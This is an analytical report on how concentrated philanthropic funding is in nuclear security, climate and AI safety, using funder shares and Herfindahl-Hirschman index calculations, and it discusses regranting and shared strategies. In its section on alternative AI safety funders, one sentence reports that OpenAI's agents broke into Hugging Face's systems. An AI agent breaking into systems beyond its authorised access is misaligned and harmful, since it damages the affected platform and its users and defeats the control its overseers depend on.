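# Funder Concentration in Nuclear Security, Climate and AI Safety Philanthropy

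## The three fields and their main funders

Private donors pay for much of the independent research and advocacy on nuclear weapons, climate change and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies spend far more on building weapons, power plants and AI models than any donor could. But a think tank, university centre or campaign group that wants to question their work often cannot take their money, or prefers not to, so it turns to philanthropy. In each field, a few donors have supplied a large part of that philanthropy for years. A donor is a *dominant funder* when its share of a field's philanthropic money is so large that no other donor could replace it for most of the groups it supports.

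### How grantmaking works

A private foundation is a charity whose money comes from one source, usually a person, a family or a company. The founder typically gives it a large sum, which it invests, making grants out of the returns. US law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their investments each year but lets the board choose the causes. Because a foundation does not depend on customers, voters or public donations, it can fund slow or unpopular work for decades, but its board can also end that funding when it wants to.

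A grantee is an organisation or person that receives a grant. Grantees mostly deal with a programme officer, a foundation employee who knows the subject, looks for promising groups, reads proposals and recommends grants. Programme officers' power varies by funder. At Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in AI safety, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

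Project support pays for a defined piece of work. In October 2025, the Carnegie Corporation of New York announced seven such grants, each between $300,000 and $500,000 (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). The foundation had chosen the theme, the effect of new technologies on nuclear risk, and had listed the gaps in knowledge it wanted applicants to fill. General support, also known as unrestricted or general operating support, funds the whole organization, which can spend it on salaries, rent or questions of its own. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes an example from outside AI safety, $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 community groups, or about $307,000 each on average. These grants are similar in size to Carnegie's, but the recipients have far more say over how to spend them. Nobody knows how much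 general support the climate field receives, because funders label it inconsistently, as Menon and Dooley (2026) note in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*.

A regrantor receives money from foundations and passes it on as its own grants. Foundations use regrantors where they lack staff or local knowledge. Menon, a vice-president at the climate regrantor ClimateWorks, lists the obstacles to giving in an unfamiliar region: too few staff to vet applicants, few known grantees, and the cost of complying with cross-border gift rules. A regional regrantor can deal with most of these more cheaply, but it also makes the final choice of grantee, so the original donor gives up some control.

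### Nuclear security

Philanthropy in nuclear security pays people outside government to study how states can avoid nuclear war, reduce their arsenals and stop others from getting weapons material. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a private foundation in Chicago, had supported work on peace since the 1970s and set up a formal programme in 1984. According to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, Jerome Wiesner, a board member who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on science, pushed for the programme. He recruited its first director, Ruth Adams, from the Pugwash Conferences, an international peace organisation. The board spent part of the first year debating whether to focus on nuclear threats or on the wider causes of war, and chose a flexible programme to bring new people and disciplines into a field it considered underfunded.

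The MacArthur Foundation made nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million in all, an average of about $275,000 a grant and $14 million a year. The money went to policy studies, fellowships, journalism, art and contacts between American and Soviet scientists. In 1987 one grant paid for US scientists and environmentalists to board a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles and take part in joint measurements. John Holdren, then on MacArthur's board, doubted that any other funder would have paid for the trip. MacArthur also credits its grantees with many of the ideas behind the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States helped to dismantle former Soviet weapons. This account is MacArthur's own, and most of the people it quotes had worked for the foundation or received its grants. MacArthur has since ended its nuclear grantmaking.

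Carnegie Corporation of New York, founded in 1911, has been the other long-standing foundation in the field. Over four decades it made more than 600 nuclear grants worth more than $160 million, not adjusted for inflation. That is about $4 million a year and less than a third of MacArthur's total, though the average grant was about the same size. Carnegie now describes itself as the "largest remaining" philanthropic funder of nuclear security. It also leads a consortium of private funders that announced commitments of about $10 million in April 2025. The Ploughshares Fund, a smaller grantmaker in San Francisco, raises its money from individuals and other foundations.

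### Climate

Climate philanthropy is older than most of its current donors and far larger than the other two fields. It focuses on mitigation, or reducing greenhouse-gas emissions, and most of the money goes to influencing people who control much larger sums. The Hewlett Foundation's *Global Climate Initiative Strategy* (2024) is typical. Hewlett funds research, education, advocacy, organising and communications to bring about public policies that direct investment towards clean technology. It concentrates on China, the United States, the European Union and India, which together produce more than half of the world's emissions.

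The climate field's older institutions grew out of a handful of American foundations. In 1991 the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Rockefeller Foundation and MacArthur created the Energy Foundation, which regrants money to groups working on energy efficiency and renewable power. The Hewlett and Packard foundations, endowed by the two founders of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, became leading climate funders in the 2000s. In 2008 they joined the McKnight Foundation in setting up ClimateWorks, which combines research, strategy and grantmaking. ClimateWorks also compiles the most widely used statistics on climate giving, which cover donors that fund it. Its income comes from foundations, including the Bezos Earth Fund and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, as Beasley (2023) reported in *Climate philanthropy report shows disappointing lack of funding*.

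Both of those donors belong to a later group whose fortunes come from technology and finance. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, pledged $10 billion to the Earth Fund in 2020. The hedge-fund manager Christopher Hohn co-founded the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, and Michael Bloomberg has financed campaigns to close coal plants. With their arrival, foundation giving for climate more than tripled in about five years, to over $4 billion a year by 2024. Hewlett, one of the older foundations, observed that its share had shrunk even though its climate budget had risen. It now sees part of its job as bringing in other funders and helping them coordinate.

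Foundations gave $6 billion for climate mitigation in 2024, 30 per cent more than in 2023 and more than double the 2020 figure, according to Menon and Dooley. ClimateWorks estimates in *Funding trends 2026* (2026) that gifts from individuals bring the total to between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, or about 2.1 per cent of all philanthropy worldwide. The range is wide because nobody can count individual gifts exactly. Even its lower end implies $5.7 billion from individuals, nearly as much as from foundations. More than 70 per cent of the foundation grants for a single country or region went to the United States and Europe.

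### AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they act against their developers' intentions. Donors in this field pay for technical research outside AI companies, for policy institutes, for independent measurement of what AI systems can do, and for courses for newcomers.

AI safety's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. Good Ventures relies on Coefficient Giving to find and investigate grants. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It has worked on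 AI safety since 2015. Across all causes, it has guided more than $4 billion of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are legally distinct, but for most of its history the latter worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It has since taken on other donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that these donors gave more than $300 million on its advice in the two years before it changed its name, but mostly to global health. By that point, therefore, they had done little to reduce Good Ventures' share of AI safety funding.

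Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers, and it was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It may pay out these commitments over several years, so its spending lags behind these figures. Individual grants have grown too. The largest so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that researches alignment (how to make AI systems act as people intend). Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, received $68 million for three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it in the previous four years.

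Other donors are much smaller. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has made grants since 2019 and gave around $35 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy people on where to give and directed more than $60 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, provided early general operating support for Longview, so the two are not wholly separate.

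The OpenAI Foundation could change this picture. It is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and it owns about a quarter of the company. A tax filing valued that stake, together with rights to further shares, at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making the foundation the largest US charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Despite its name, it is not legally a private foundation. Nearly all of this wealth is its holding in OpenAI, and the foundation started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand.

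The OpenAI Foundation's grants remain small relative to its assets. It gave about $41 million in 2025. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* that the foundation approved $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months to December 2026. Only part of that money is for AI safety, as the foundation also funds medical research and community groups. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models themselves. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that more than $130 million in grants across these four subjects was near completion.

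### Scale and the other payers

The three fields differ so much in size that the same grant can be a large share of funding in one and a small share in another. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution roughly equals what Carnegie awarded for nuclear security over four decades. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, nearly two-thirds of what MacArthur spent on nuclear issues in its history. Inflation makes the nuclear totals look somewhat smaller by comparison, since many of those grants date from the 1980s and 1990s. Climate is larger still. Foundations gave about 36 times as much for mitigation in 2024 as Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. A donor giving $15 million a year could therefore support much of the nuclear field but would be one modest funder among many in climate.

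A funder's size matters less where grantees can find the same money elsewhere. In nuclear security, governments are by far the biggest spenders. They pay for the weapons, laboratories, diplomats and international inspectors, and they also commission studies from outside institutes. The RAND Corporation, one of Carnegie's grantees in 2025, does much of its work under US government contracts. A defence ministry is less likely to pay for research that questions nuclear deterrence, which was one of the aims of MacArthur's last $30 million. Companies have little commercial reason to pay for arms control. Small donors help, but an independent critic of nuclear policy who can't get money from one foundation usually has to turn to another.

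Climate groups have more sources of funding. Investors put $2.2 trillion into clean energy in 2025, according to Menon and Dooley, several hundred times what foundations gave for mitigation the year before. Nearly all of that money pays for wind farms, grids and factories, so it cannot directly replace a grant to a policy institute. But it has created industries that support many of the same laws as the grantees and can pay for their own lobbying. Environmental groups can also raise money from members and from the individual donors who give billions of dollars a year, and governments commission a good deal of climate research.

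The main alternative funders of AI safety work are the companies whose products the field studies. Zaremba acknowledges that AI companies invest substantial resources in making their models safe, but also calls for independent institutions to evaluate them. A company may pay researchers well to do safety work in-house, but it is a less dependable funder of outside criticism of itself. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, which is a nonprofit. Governments have also begun to fund AI safety, for example through Britain's AI Security Institute. Funds that pool small gifts distribute only a few million dollars a year.

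More private money may be coming. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic go public. Stan stresses that this is a modelled projection and nobody has pledged the money. The figure also covers giving to all causes, not only AI safety, and the donors would have made their fortunes from the companies that AI safety groups are supposed to examine.

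## Funder share: how concentrated each field is

A funder's share of a field is its grants divided by all philanthropic grants to that field in the same period. If a foundation gives $15 million a year and all donors together give $47 million, its share is 32 per cent. The top-four share is the combined share of the four largest funders. It requires little data, but it can be the same for a field with four equal donors as for one with a large donor and three small ones.

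The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure competition between companies, separates those two cases. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all funders and ranges from near 0, when there are many small funders, to 10,000, when there is only one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four companies with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which have an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Four funders with shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent would have the same top-four share, 100 per cent, but an HHI of 7,300.

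Researchers often know only the largest funder's share, but they can use it to set limits on the HHI. The index is at least the square of that share, since every other funder adds something. It is at most 100 times the share, which it would reach if every funder gave the same amount. A field whose largest funder gives 32 per cent of the money therefore has an HHI between about 1,000 and 3,200.

### What counts as concentrated

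US competition authorities call a market moderately concentrated when its HHI is between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated above that. A market split equally among five companies would be above the 1,800 line, at 2,000, and one split equally among six would be just below it, at 1,667. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, in the 2023 merger guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 per cent of the market. The 1,800 line dates from 1982. The authorities raised it in 2010 and restored it in 2023, and the second Trump administration has kept the 2023 guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post's *United States market insights*.

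These thresholds apply imperfectly to philanthropy. Regulators chose them to catch mergers that would weaken competition between sellers, and they consider the change in HHI a merger causes as well as the level. Companies can also rebut the presumption with other evidence. A foundation has power over its grantees because it decides whom to pay and for what, not because it sells them anything, so it is more like the main employer in a small town than the only shop. The antitrust evidence doesn't show at what HHI that kind of power begins. The index also doesn't measure the amount of money involved, so a $50 million field and a $5 billion field can have the same score. It is more useful for comparing fields than for judging whether any of them is too concentrated.

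A funder's share also depends on the denominator, the total by which its grants are divided. *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (Snyder 2024) gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who told Congress in 2020 that Amazon accounted for less than 1 per cent of a $25 trillion global retail market. Amazon's share of a narrower market, such as online shopping in the United States, would be much larger. In philanthropy, an analyst also has to decide whether to include individual donors, whether to count money when a funder promises it or when the funder pays it, and whether to credit a regrantor's grants to the regrantor or to the original donor.

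### Nuclear security

Alexandra Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year. She used data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations where she had worked. MacArthur's nuclear grants averaged about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, which gives it a funder share of 32 per cent. MacArthur's own estimate was about 45 per cent.

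Part of the gap may come from different estimates of MacArthur's giving. Longley (2020), in *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders*, reported that MacArthur had given around $20 million a year since 2015, or about $100 million in all. $20 million a year would be 43 per cent of Toma's total, close to MacArthur's estimate. The two accounts of MacArthur's spending may be compatible. GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy* (2015) put MacArthur's 2014 budget at about $10 million. Adding that to the $100 million and dividing by the seven years from 2014 to 2020 gives just under $16 million a year, very near Toma's average. If so, Toma's figure is lower because it includes 2014, before MacArthur enlarged its programme, while the $20 million figure covers only the years after.

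MacArthur's share also depends on which total it is measured against. Its estimate covered philanthropic funding for civil society groups, mainly in the United States, which may be a smaller pool than all private grants on nuclear issues. Totals also vary by year. Longley gives $37 million for nuclear grants in 2018, and MacArthur's share of that would be 41 per cent at $15 million a year or 54 per cent at $20 million. The share is much lower under a broader definition of the field. In the same data, grants for peace and security as a whole came to roughly $240 million in 2018, of which $20 million is 8 per cent. But most of that $240 million went to other subjects, so the 8 per cent figure is a poor guide to the choices open to an expert on nuclear weapons.

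Nuclear security philanthropy was at least moderately concentrated on either of the two main estimates of MacArthur's share. The lower estimate, 32 per cent, puts the HHI above 1,000 before counting any other donor. Carnegie, the other large funder, planned about $8 million of nuclear grants in 2020, according to Longley. That is 17 per cent of Toma's total, and it raises the minimum HHI to about 1,300. If no other donor gave more than Carnegie, the maximum is about 2,200. MacArthur's own estimate, 45 per cent, puts the HHI above 2,000 whatever the other donors gave, which makes the field highly concentrated.

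For 2014, GiveWell estimated that MacArthur and Carnegie each had a budget of about $10 million, that the Ploughshares Fund made about $5.5 million in grants, and that Stanton (using a 2012 figure) and the Skoll Global Threats Fund each gave around $2 million. These amounts add up to about $29 million, in line with GiveWell's estimate of roughly $30 million a year from major foundations. On these figures, MacArthur and Carnegie each had about 34 per cent of the total, the top four funders had 95 per cent, and the HHI was about 2,800. Hewlett was then leaving the field, and including it at its earlier level of $4 million a year lowers the HHI to about 2,300.

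GiveWell called its study a shallow overview. The list may count some dollars twice, once as a foundation's grant and again as Ploughshares' own, because Hewlett and Skoll both gave money to Ploughshares. It also leaves out the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that runs its own projects and gets most of its money from sources other than foundations. NTI had a budget of $17–18 million in 2015, more than MacArthur or Carnegie spent on the subject. Adding all of it to the total would cut MacArthur's share from about a third to about a fifth. But NTI passed on only about 30 per cent of its budget to other organisations, mostly through contracts for projects it had designed, so it was a much smaller alternative for a university centre seeking a grant than its budget suggests.

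Changes in Carnegie's share are harder to measure. It was about a third in 2014 and 17 per cent on the later figures, but the first comes from a list of major funders and the second from a database that includes minor ones, so the real decline may be smaller. Estimates of Carnegie's lifetime giving also vary with the definition used. Carnegie has reported more than $160 million of nuclear grants over four decades, while Longley puts the total at $250 million for work on nuclear risk across several of its programmes. Carnegie was still giving at a similar rate in January 2026, when it made a round of grants to 20 organisations, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026).

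### Climate

The most detailed count of climate grants by funder covers the United States from 2011 to 2015. In *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (2018), the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet compiled 2,502 grants worth $556.7 million from 19 foundations. He chose the foundations for their record in climate and energy, their association with particular approaches, and the availability of their grant records. He searched the larger foundations' databases for terms such as "carbon", "solar" and "fracking", and took other grants from websites and tax filings. He then sorted the grants by purpose, such as promoting renewable energy or opposing coal.

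The Energy Foundation, a regrantor, was the largest funder in the sample, distributing $95.8 million (17 per cent). Hewlett followed with $70.2 million (13 per cent), the Kresge Foundation with $69.5 million (12 per cent) and MacArthur with $53.3 million (10 per cent). These four gave 52 per cent of the money. Squaring and adding all 19 shares gives an HHI of about 910, just below the range that regulators call moderately concentrated.

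Nisbet warns that his totals probably fall well short of the real ones. He had only two years of data for ClimateWorks and for Bloomberg's foundation, and four for the Schmidt Family Foundation and Skoll. He left out the Sea Change Foundation, an important climate funder, because it published too little about its grants. The shortfall is clearest for Bloomberg, whose foundation appears with $23.7 million. Nisbet cites an estimate that Bloomberg had spent $164 million since 2011 on campaigns to close American coal plants. That estimate runs past 2015 and includes gifts made outside the foundation, but if a little over half of the money was spent within the five years, Bloomberg was a larger funder than the Energy Foundation.

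Restricting the sample to 19 foundations, by contrast, overstates concentration because it leaves smaller donors out of the total. The ten largest funders in Nisbet's data gave 83 per cent of the money. Kavate and Harris (2021), in *Climate Change and Clean Energy Philanthropy*, found that the top ten foundations accounted for about half of American climate funding in recent years. If Nisbet's funders kept their relative sizes but the top ten held only half of the total, the Energy Foundation's share would fall from 17 to 10 per cent, the top-four share from 52 to 31 per cent, and the HHI from 910 to a little over 330. The HHI falls fastest because it squares the shares. The years and methods differ, so this is only a rough correction, but it suggests that 910 is too high for the whole American field.

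#### Regranted money

Regranting can make the same dollar appear more than once in grant totals. Between 2011 and 2015, seven foundations gave ClimateWorks $428.4 million to redistribute, nearly 70 per cent of it from Packard. The Energy Foundation received about $155.4 million, including $76.1 million through ClimateWorks. A dollar could go from Packard to ClimateWorks, then to the Energy Foundation, then to a campaign group, and would be counted three times in a sum of every foundation's grants.

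Nisbet lists these large transfers to the two regrantors separately. He counts the money in his main table only when a regrantor gives it to an American grantee, and he credits it to the regrantor. This avoids double counting and shows whose staff chose the grantee, but it hides the original funder. Packard ranks only tenth in the main table, with $23.5 million, although it gave ClimateWorks $298.7 million over the same period.

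The alternative is to trace regrants back to the foundations that paid for them. Nisbet's figures allow a rough version of this if we assume that each regrantor drew on its donors in proportion to what they had given. Hewlett then becomes the largest funder, with at least 17 per cent, and Packard rises from 4 to at least 12 per cent, about level with Kresge. Overall concentration hardly changes. The HHI would be between about 910 and 1,080, depending on which foundations provided the small share of the money that cannot be traced from these figures. Crediting the regrantors is therefore misleading about who funded the field, but it gives a fairly accurate measure of concentration.

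Both calculations still treat each foundation as a separate decision-maker. Eight of the 19 had followed a common strategy, set out in the 2007 report *Design to Win*, and together they gave 61 per cent of the money. Counting them as one funder would raise the HHI to nearly 4,000. That would be right only if the eight chose their grants jointly, which cannot be determined from the grant totals.

#### Hewlett and the world total

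Each funder's share looks smaller when measured against worldwide giving. Nisbet's sample averages $111 million a year, while foundations around the world gave nearly $900 million for climate mitigation in 2015, according to Devex's *Climate change philanthropy is rising but not quickly enough*. The Energy Foundation's American grants were about 2 per cent of that worldwide total. But a group lobbying Ohio's legislature could not apply for most of the $900 million, so the national total is closer to the funding available to it.

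Even the worldwide totals are uncertain. In *The failure of climate philanthropy*, Gunther (2018) could only narrow annual spending on climate change to between $600 million and $1.2 billion. He reported that ClimateWorks had taken in $1.3 billion since 2008, or about $130 million a year. That is 11 to 22 per cent of the total, depending on which end of the range is used. Later estimates are better, but ClimateWorks still revises them. It first put foundation giving for 2020 at $1.9 billion or more, while *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) gives $2.3 billion for that year. A funder's share calculated from the first figure would have been about a fifth too high.

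Any single-year share of climate funding from around 2008 depends heavily on how the analyst records one Hewlett grant. In 2008 Hewlett committed $500 million, the largest grant in its history, to help create ClimateWorks, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics*. Climate philanthropy had been running at about $177 million a year before then, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Designed to Win Climate Policy Fights*. If other giving had stayed at that level, the full grant would have been 74 per cent of all climate funding in 2008. But Hewlett promised the money in five annual instalments of $100 million, each of which would have been 36 per cent of that year's funding. Scientific American's *Charities Warm to Climate* reported that foundation giving for climate would probably fall from its 2008 peak because Hewlett would not repeat the donation.

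Larry Kramer, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, told Alliance magazine (2021) that Hewlett had been the world's largest climate funder in 2007 but that several others had since overtaken it. In November 2017 the foundation approved $600 million for climate over five years, or $120 million a year. Based on the totals in Esmaeili and colleagues, that annual amount was about 7 per cent of what foundations worldwide gave for mitigation in 2019 and about 3 per cent of what they gave in 2022.

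Kramer was asking Hewlett's board for a 40 per cent increase. If the board agreed and the increase applied to the $120 million, the new budget would be about $168 million a year, or 2.8 per cent of the $6 billion that foundations gave for mitigation in 2024. This share is an estimate based on an older budget rather than on Hewlett's 2024 grants. Including individual donors reduces it to between 0.9 and 1.4 per cent. Kramer said the increase was mostly meant to preserve Hewlett's position and voice in the field, and that new funders had made it harder to hire programme officers.

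The Bezos Earth Fund is more likely to be the largest climate funder today. It plans to spend $10 billion by 2030, according to Alliance magazine. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $1 billion a year, about 17 per cent of foundation giving for mitigation in 2024. The true share is probably lower, because the fund also pays for nature conservation, including $2 billion that Bezos committed in 2021 to restoring habitats. If no other foundation gave more than 17 per cent of the total, the worldwide HHI for 2024 was below 1,700, and probably far below, because several unrelated fortunes each provide hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

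### AI safety

AI safety has fewer funders than climate, but its totals are less reliable because no organisation publishes an annual count like ClimateWorks's. The best available figures combine public grant databases with funders' announcements and some guesses. By these estimates, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million in 2025, Longview Philanthropy about $60 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $35 million. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave about $10 million, as did the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. Two small grantmakers, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, gave about $9 million between them.

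These sums total $554 million. Coefficient Giving gave 72 per cent of it, and the top four funders together gave 95 per cent. The HHI is about 5,400, three times the level at which regulators call a market highly concentrated. Coefficient Giving's share accounts for about 5,200 of those points, and the other seven funders' shares account for fewer than 200.

The $400 million is approximate. It is the sum of public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Using Coefficient Giving's own, narrower figure of $351 million lowers the share to 70 per cent and the HHI to about 5,100. Coefficient Giving makes some grants it does not announce, and counting them would raise its share. The list also omits wealthy individuals who give directly to AI safety groups. Counting their gifts would lower Coefficient Giving's share, but the gifts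 would have to total almost $250 million a year to bring it down to half.

Some money appears twice here, as it does in climate. Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making its own grants in 2026, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund has made grants through Manifund. These sums are too small to change the result. Longview is a bigger problem because it mostly advises other donors, so counting it as one funder combines money that belongs to several of them. Splitting its 2025 total among them could lower the HHI by at most about 120 points.

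The trend before 2026 is hard to establish, but there is some evidence from the two largest funders. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 on its narrower definition, and Longview's total more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. Coefficient Giving gave about six times as much as Longview in both years, so the gap between them did not narrow in relative terms even as the field grew quickly.

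The field is projected to become less concentrated in 2026. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about $1 billion, Longview could direct $350 million, the OpenAI Foundation could give $250 million, and Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million. With five smaller funders, the total comes to $1.78 billion, more than three times the 2025 figure. Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 56 per cent and the HHI to about 3,800, even though its own giving would more than double. The top four would still provide about 95 per cent of the total, but Longview and the OpenAI Foundation would together provide a third.

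The estimates for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are the weakest in the projection. The Longview estimate doubles the amount Longview added in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation estimate is a guess at how much of its planned $1 billion for all causes will go to its AI resilience programme, only part of which concerns AI safety. If none of that programme's money counted as AI safety, Coefficient Giving's share would be 65 per cent and the HHI about 4,800. Coefficient Giving may also exceed its forecast, as it committed $352 million in August alone. Its share in 2026 is therefore likely to be lower than in 2025, but probably still above half.

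### Comparing the fields

A funder's dominance depends on how hard it would be to replace, and its share of funding gives a first idea of that. To match Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants on top of their own, the other listed AI safety funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did. The other nuclear funders would have had to increase their giving by about half to match MacArthur, or by about four-fifths on MacArthur's own estimate of its share. In Nisbet's climate sample, the other funders could have matched the Energy Foundation by giving about a fifth more. Other foundations could have matched Hewlett in 2024 by giving 3 per cent more.

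On these figures, Coefficient Giving was clearly a dominant funder of AI safety in 2025. MacArthur was probably a dominant funder of nuclear security, where few other foundations were active. No single foundation dominated climate funding during the years Nisbet studied, although Hewlett may have come close around 2008. The rows below count different kinds of money, so small differences between them mean little. The gap between AI safety and climate is large enough to remain whichever totals are used for individual funders.

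| Field and period | Money counted | Largest funder's share | Top-four share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security, 2014 | Five main funders, about $29 million | MacArthur and Carnegie, 34% each | 95% | About 2,800 |
| Nuclear security, 2014–2020 | All private grants on nuclear issues, about $47 million a year | MacArthur, 32% | At least 49% | About 1,300–2,200 |
| Nuclear security, MacArthur's own estimate | Grants to civil society groups, mainly in the US | MacArthur, 45% | Unknown | Above 2,000 |
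| Climate, US, 2011–2015 | 19 foundations, $557 million, credited to regrantors | Energy Foundation, 17% | 52% | About 910 |
| Climate, US, 2011–2015 | The same grants, traced back to original donors | Hewlett, at least 17% | 52–56% | About 910–1,080 |
| Climate, worldwide, 2024 | Foundation grants for mitigation, $6 billion | Probably Bezos Earth Fund, up to 17% | Unknown | Probably well below 1,700 |
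| AI safety, 2025 | Eight funders, about $554 million | Coefficient Giving, 72% | 95% | About 5,400 |
| AI safety, 2026 (projected) | Nine funders, about $1.8 billion | Coefficient Giving, 56% | 96% | About 3,800 |

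## Joint strategies, regranting and advice: when separate funders decide as one

Funder shares measure who pays for a field's work, but there may be fewer decision-makers than funders. Suppose ten foundations each give 10 per cent of a field's money. The HHI is 10 × 10² = 1,000. If all ten follow the same strategy, they act as one decision-maker with 100 per cent of the money, and the HHI is 100² = 10,000. If four of them follow it and the other six decide separately, the HHI is 40² + 6 × 10² = 2,200.

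The first calculation measures the concentration of money, and the other two measure the concentration of decisions. The results differ when a field has *coordinated funders*, legally separate donors who follow one strategy, one adviser or one regrantor. Real funders rarely agree on everything, so 10,000 is an upper limit. Decisions can also be less concentrated than money. A single donor who lets ten independent judges each give away a tenth of the money has an HHI of 10,000 for money but only 1,000 for decisions, provided the donor accepts their choices. After one refusal, an applicant mainly needs to know whether anyone else with money to give would assess the proposal afresh.

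### Regranting: the Energy Foundation

When Rockefeller, MacArthur and Pew set up the Energy Foundation in 1991, they let a single staff choose grants for all three. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Energy Foundation* puts their combined pledge that year at $20 million, while the Rockefeller Foundation describes a commitment of $100 million over ten years. The $20 million may be the first part of the $100 million. The MacArthur Foundation says it contributed $50 million.

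The founders paid in large block grants, and the Energy Foundation's staff picked the grantees. If the staff turned a group down, it lost its chance at all the pooled money. The founders' main way to say no was to cut their block grants, which would hurt every grantee, not just the ones they disliked. They could still fund a rejected group directly, but a foundation that had handed most of its budget to a regrantor had less left to do so.

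Critics argued that funders with different philosophies and grantees had ended up backing one business-friendly approach. But Nisbet cites a 2007 study by Delfin and Tang, which found that the Energy Foundation, Packard, Hewlett and other funders supported local activists as well as national centrist groups. A single staff can therefore fund different kinds of groups, but applicants depend on its wanting to do so.

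According to Gunther, large foundations kept using regrantors because they wanted experts to decide where the money would do the most good. He reported that the Energy Foundation took in $940 million between 2008 and early 2018.

Small donors use the same arrangement. In 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to a fund for emerging risks such as AI, and Longview Philanthropy's staff chose the grants. If every donor had given the same amount, the HHI for money would have been about 5, while the HHI for decisions was 10,000. The average gift was about $690, too little to justify much research by the donor. Such a donor loses less by giving up the choice of grantee than a foundation with its own programme officers does.

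### A shared strategy: Design to Win and ClimateWorks

Foundations that share a strategy each keep their own money, and each board can refuse any grant. But before proposals reach the boards, the strategy affects what kinds of proposal programme officers look for. A group whose work falls outside the strategy can receive refusals from several foundations for the same reason.

Six foundations (Hewlett, Packard, Energy, Doris Duke, Joyce and Oak) commissioned *Design to Win*, the climate field's best-known plan, which the consulting firm California Environmental Associates wrote in 2007. It proposed cutting emissions by 30 gigatonnes by 2030, mainly through policies such as carbon pricing and support for renewable energy. It also recommended that philanthropists triple their climate and energy funding, from $210 million a year by its count to more than $600 million.

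Nisbet names eight funders that either paid into ClimateWorks or planned their own grants around the report. Between 2008 and 2011 this network distributed more than $368 million, over half of it to just 25 groups. Joint decisions would probably produce that overlap, but it could also arise if each funder separately preferred large, established organisations.

ClimateWorks went further. At its launch in 2008, its three founders pledged more than $1 billion over five years, roughly doubling annual giving for climate mitigation, according to *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020). The consulting firm McKinsey, which received nearly $45 million, developed most of the strategy. It divided the world into six regions and the economy into five sectors, then estimated how much carbon philanthropy could save in each square of the resulting 30-square grid, which ClimateWorks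 staff called the "Sudoku". ClimateWorks also wanted new donors to align their grants with the grid, so they would have funded the existing plan rather than set their own priorities.

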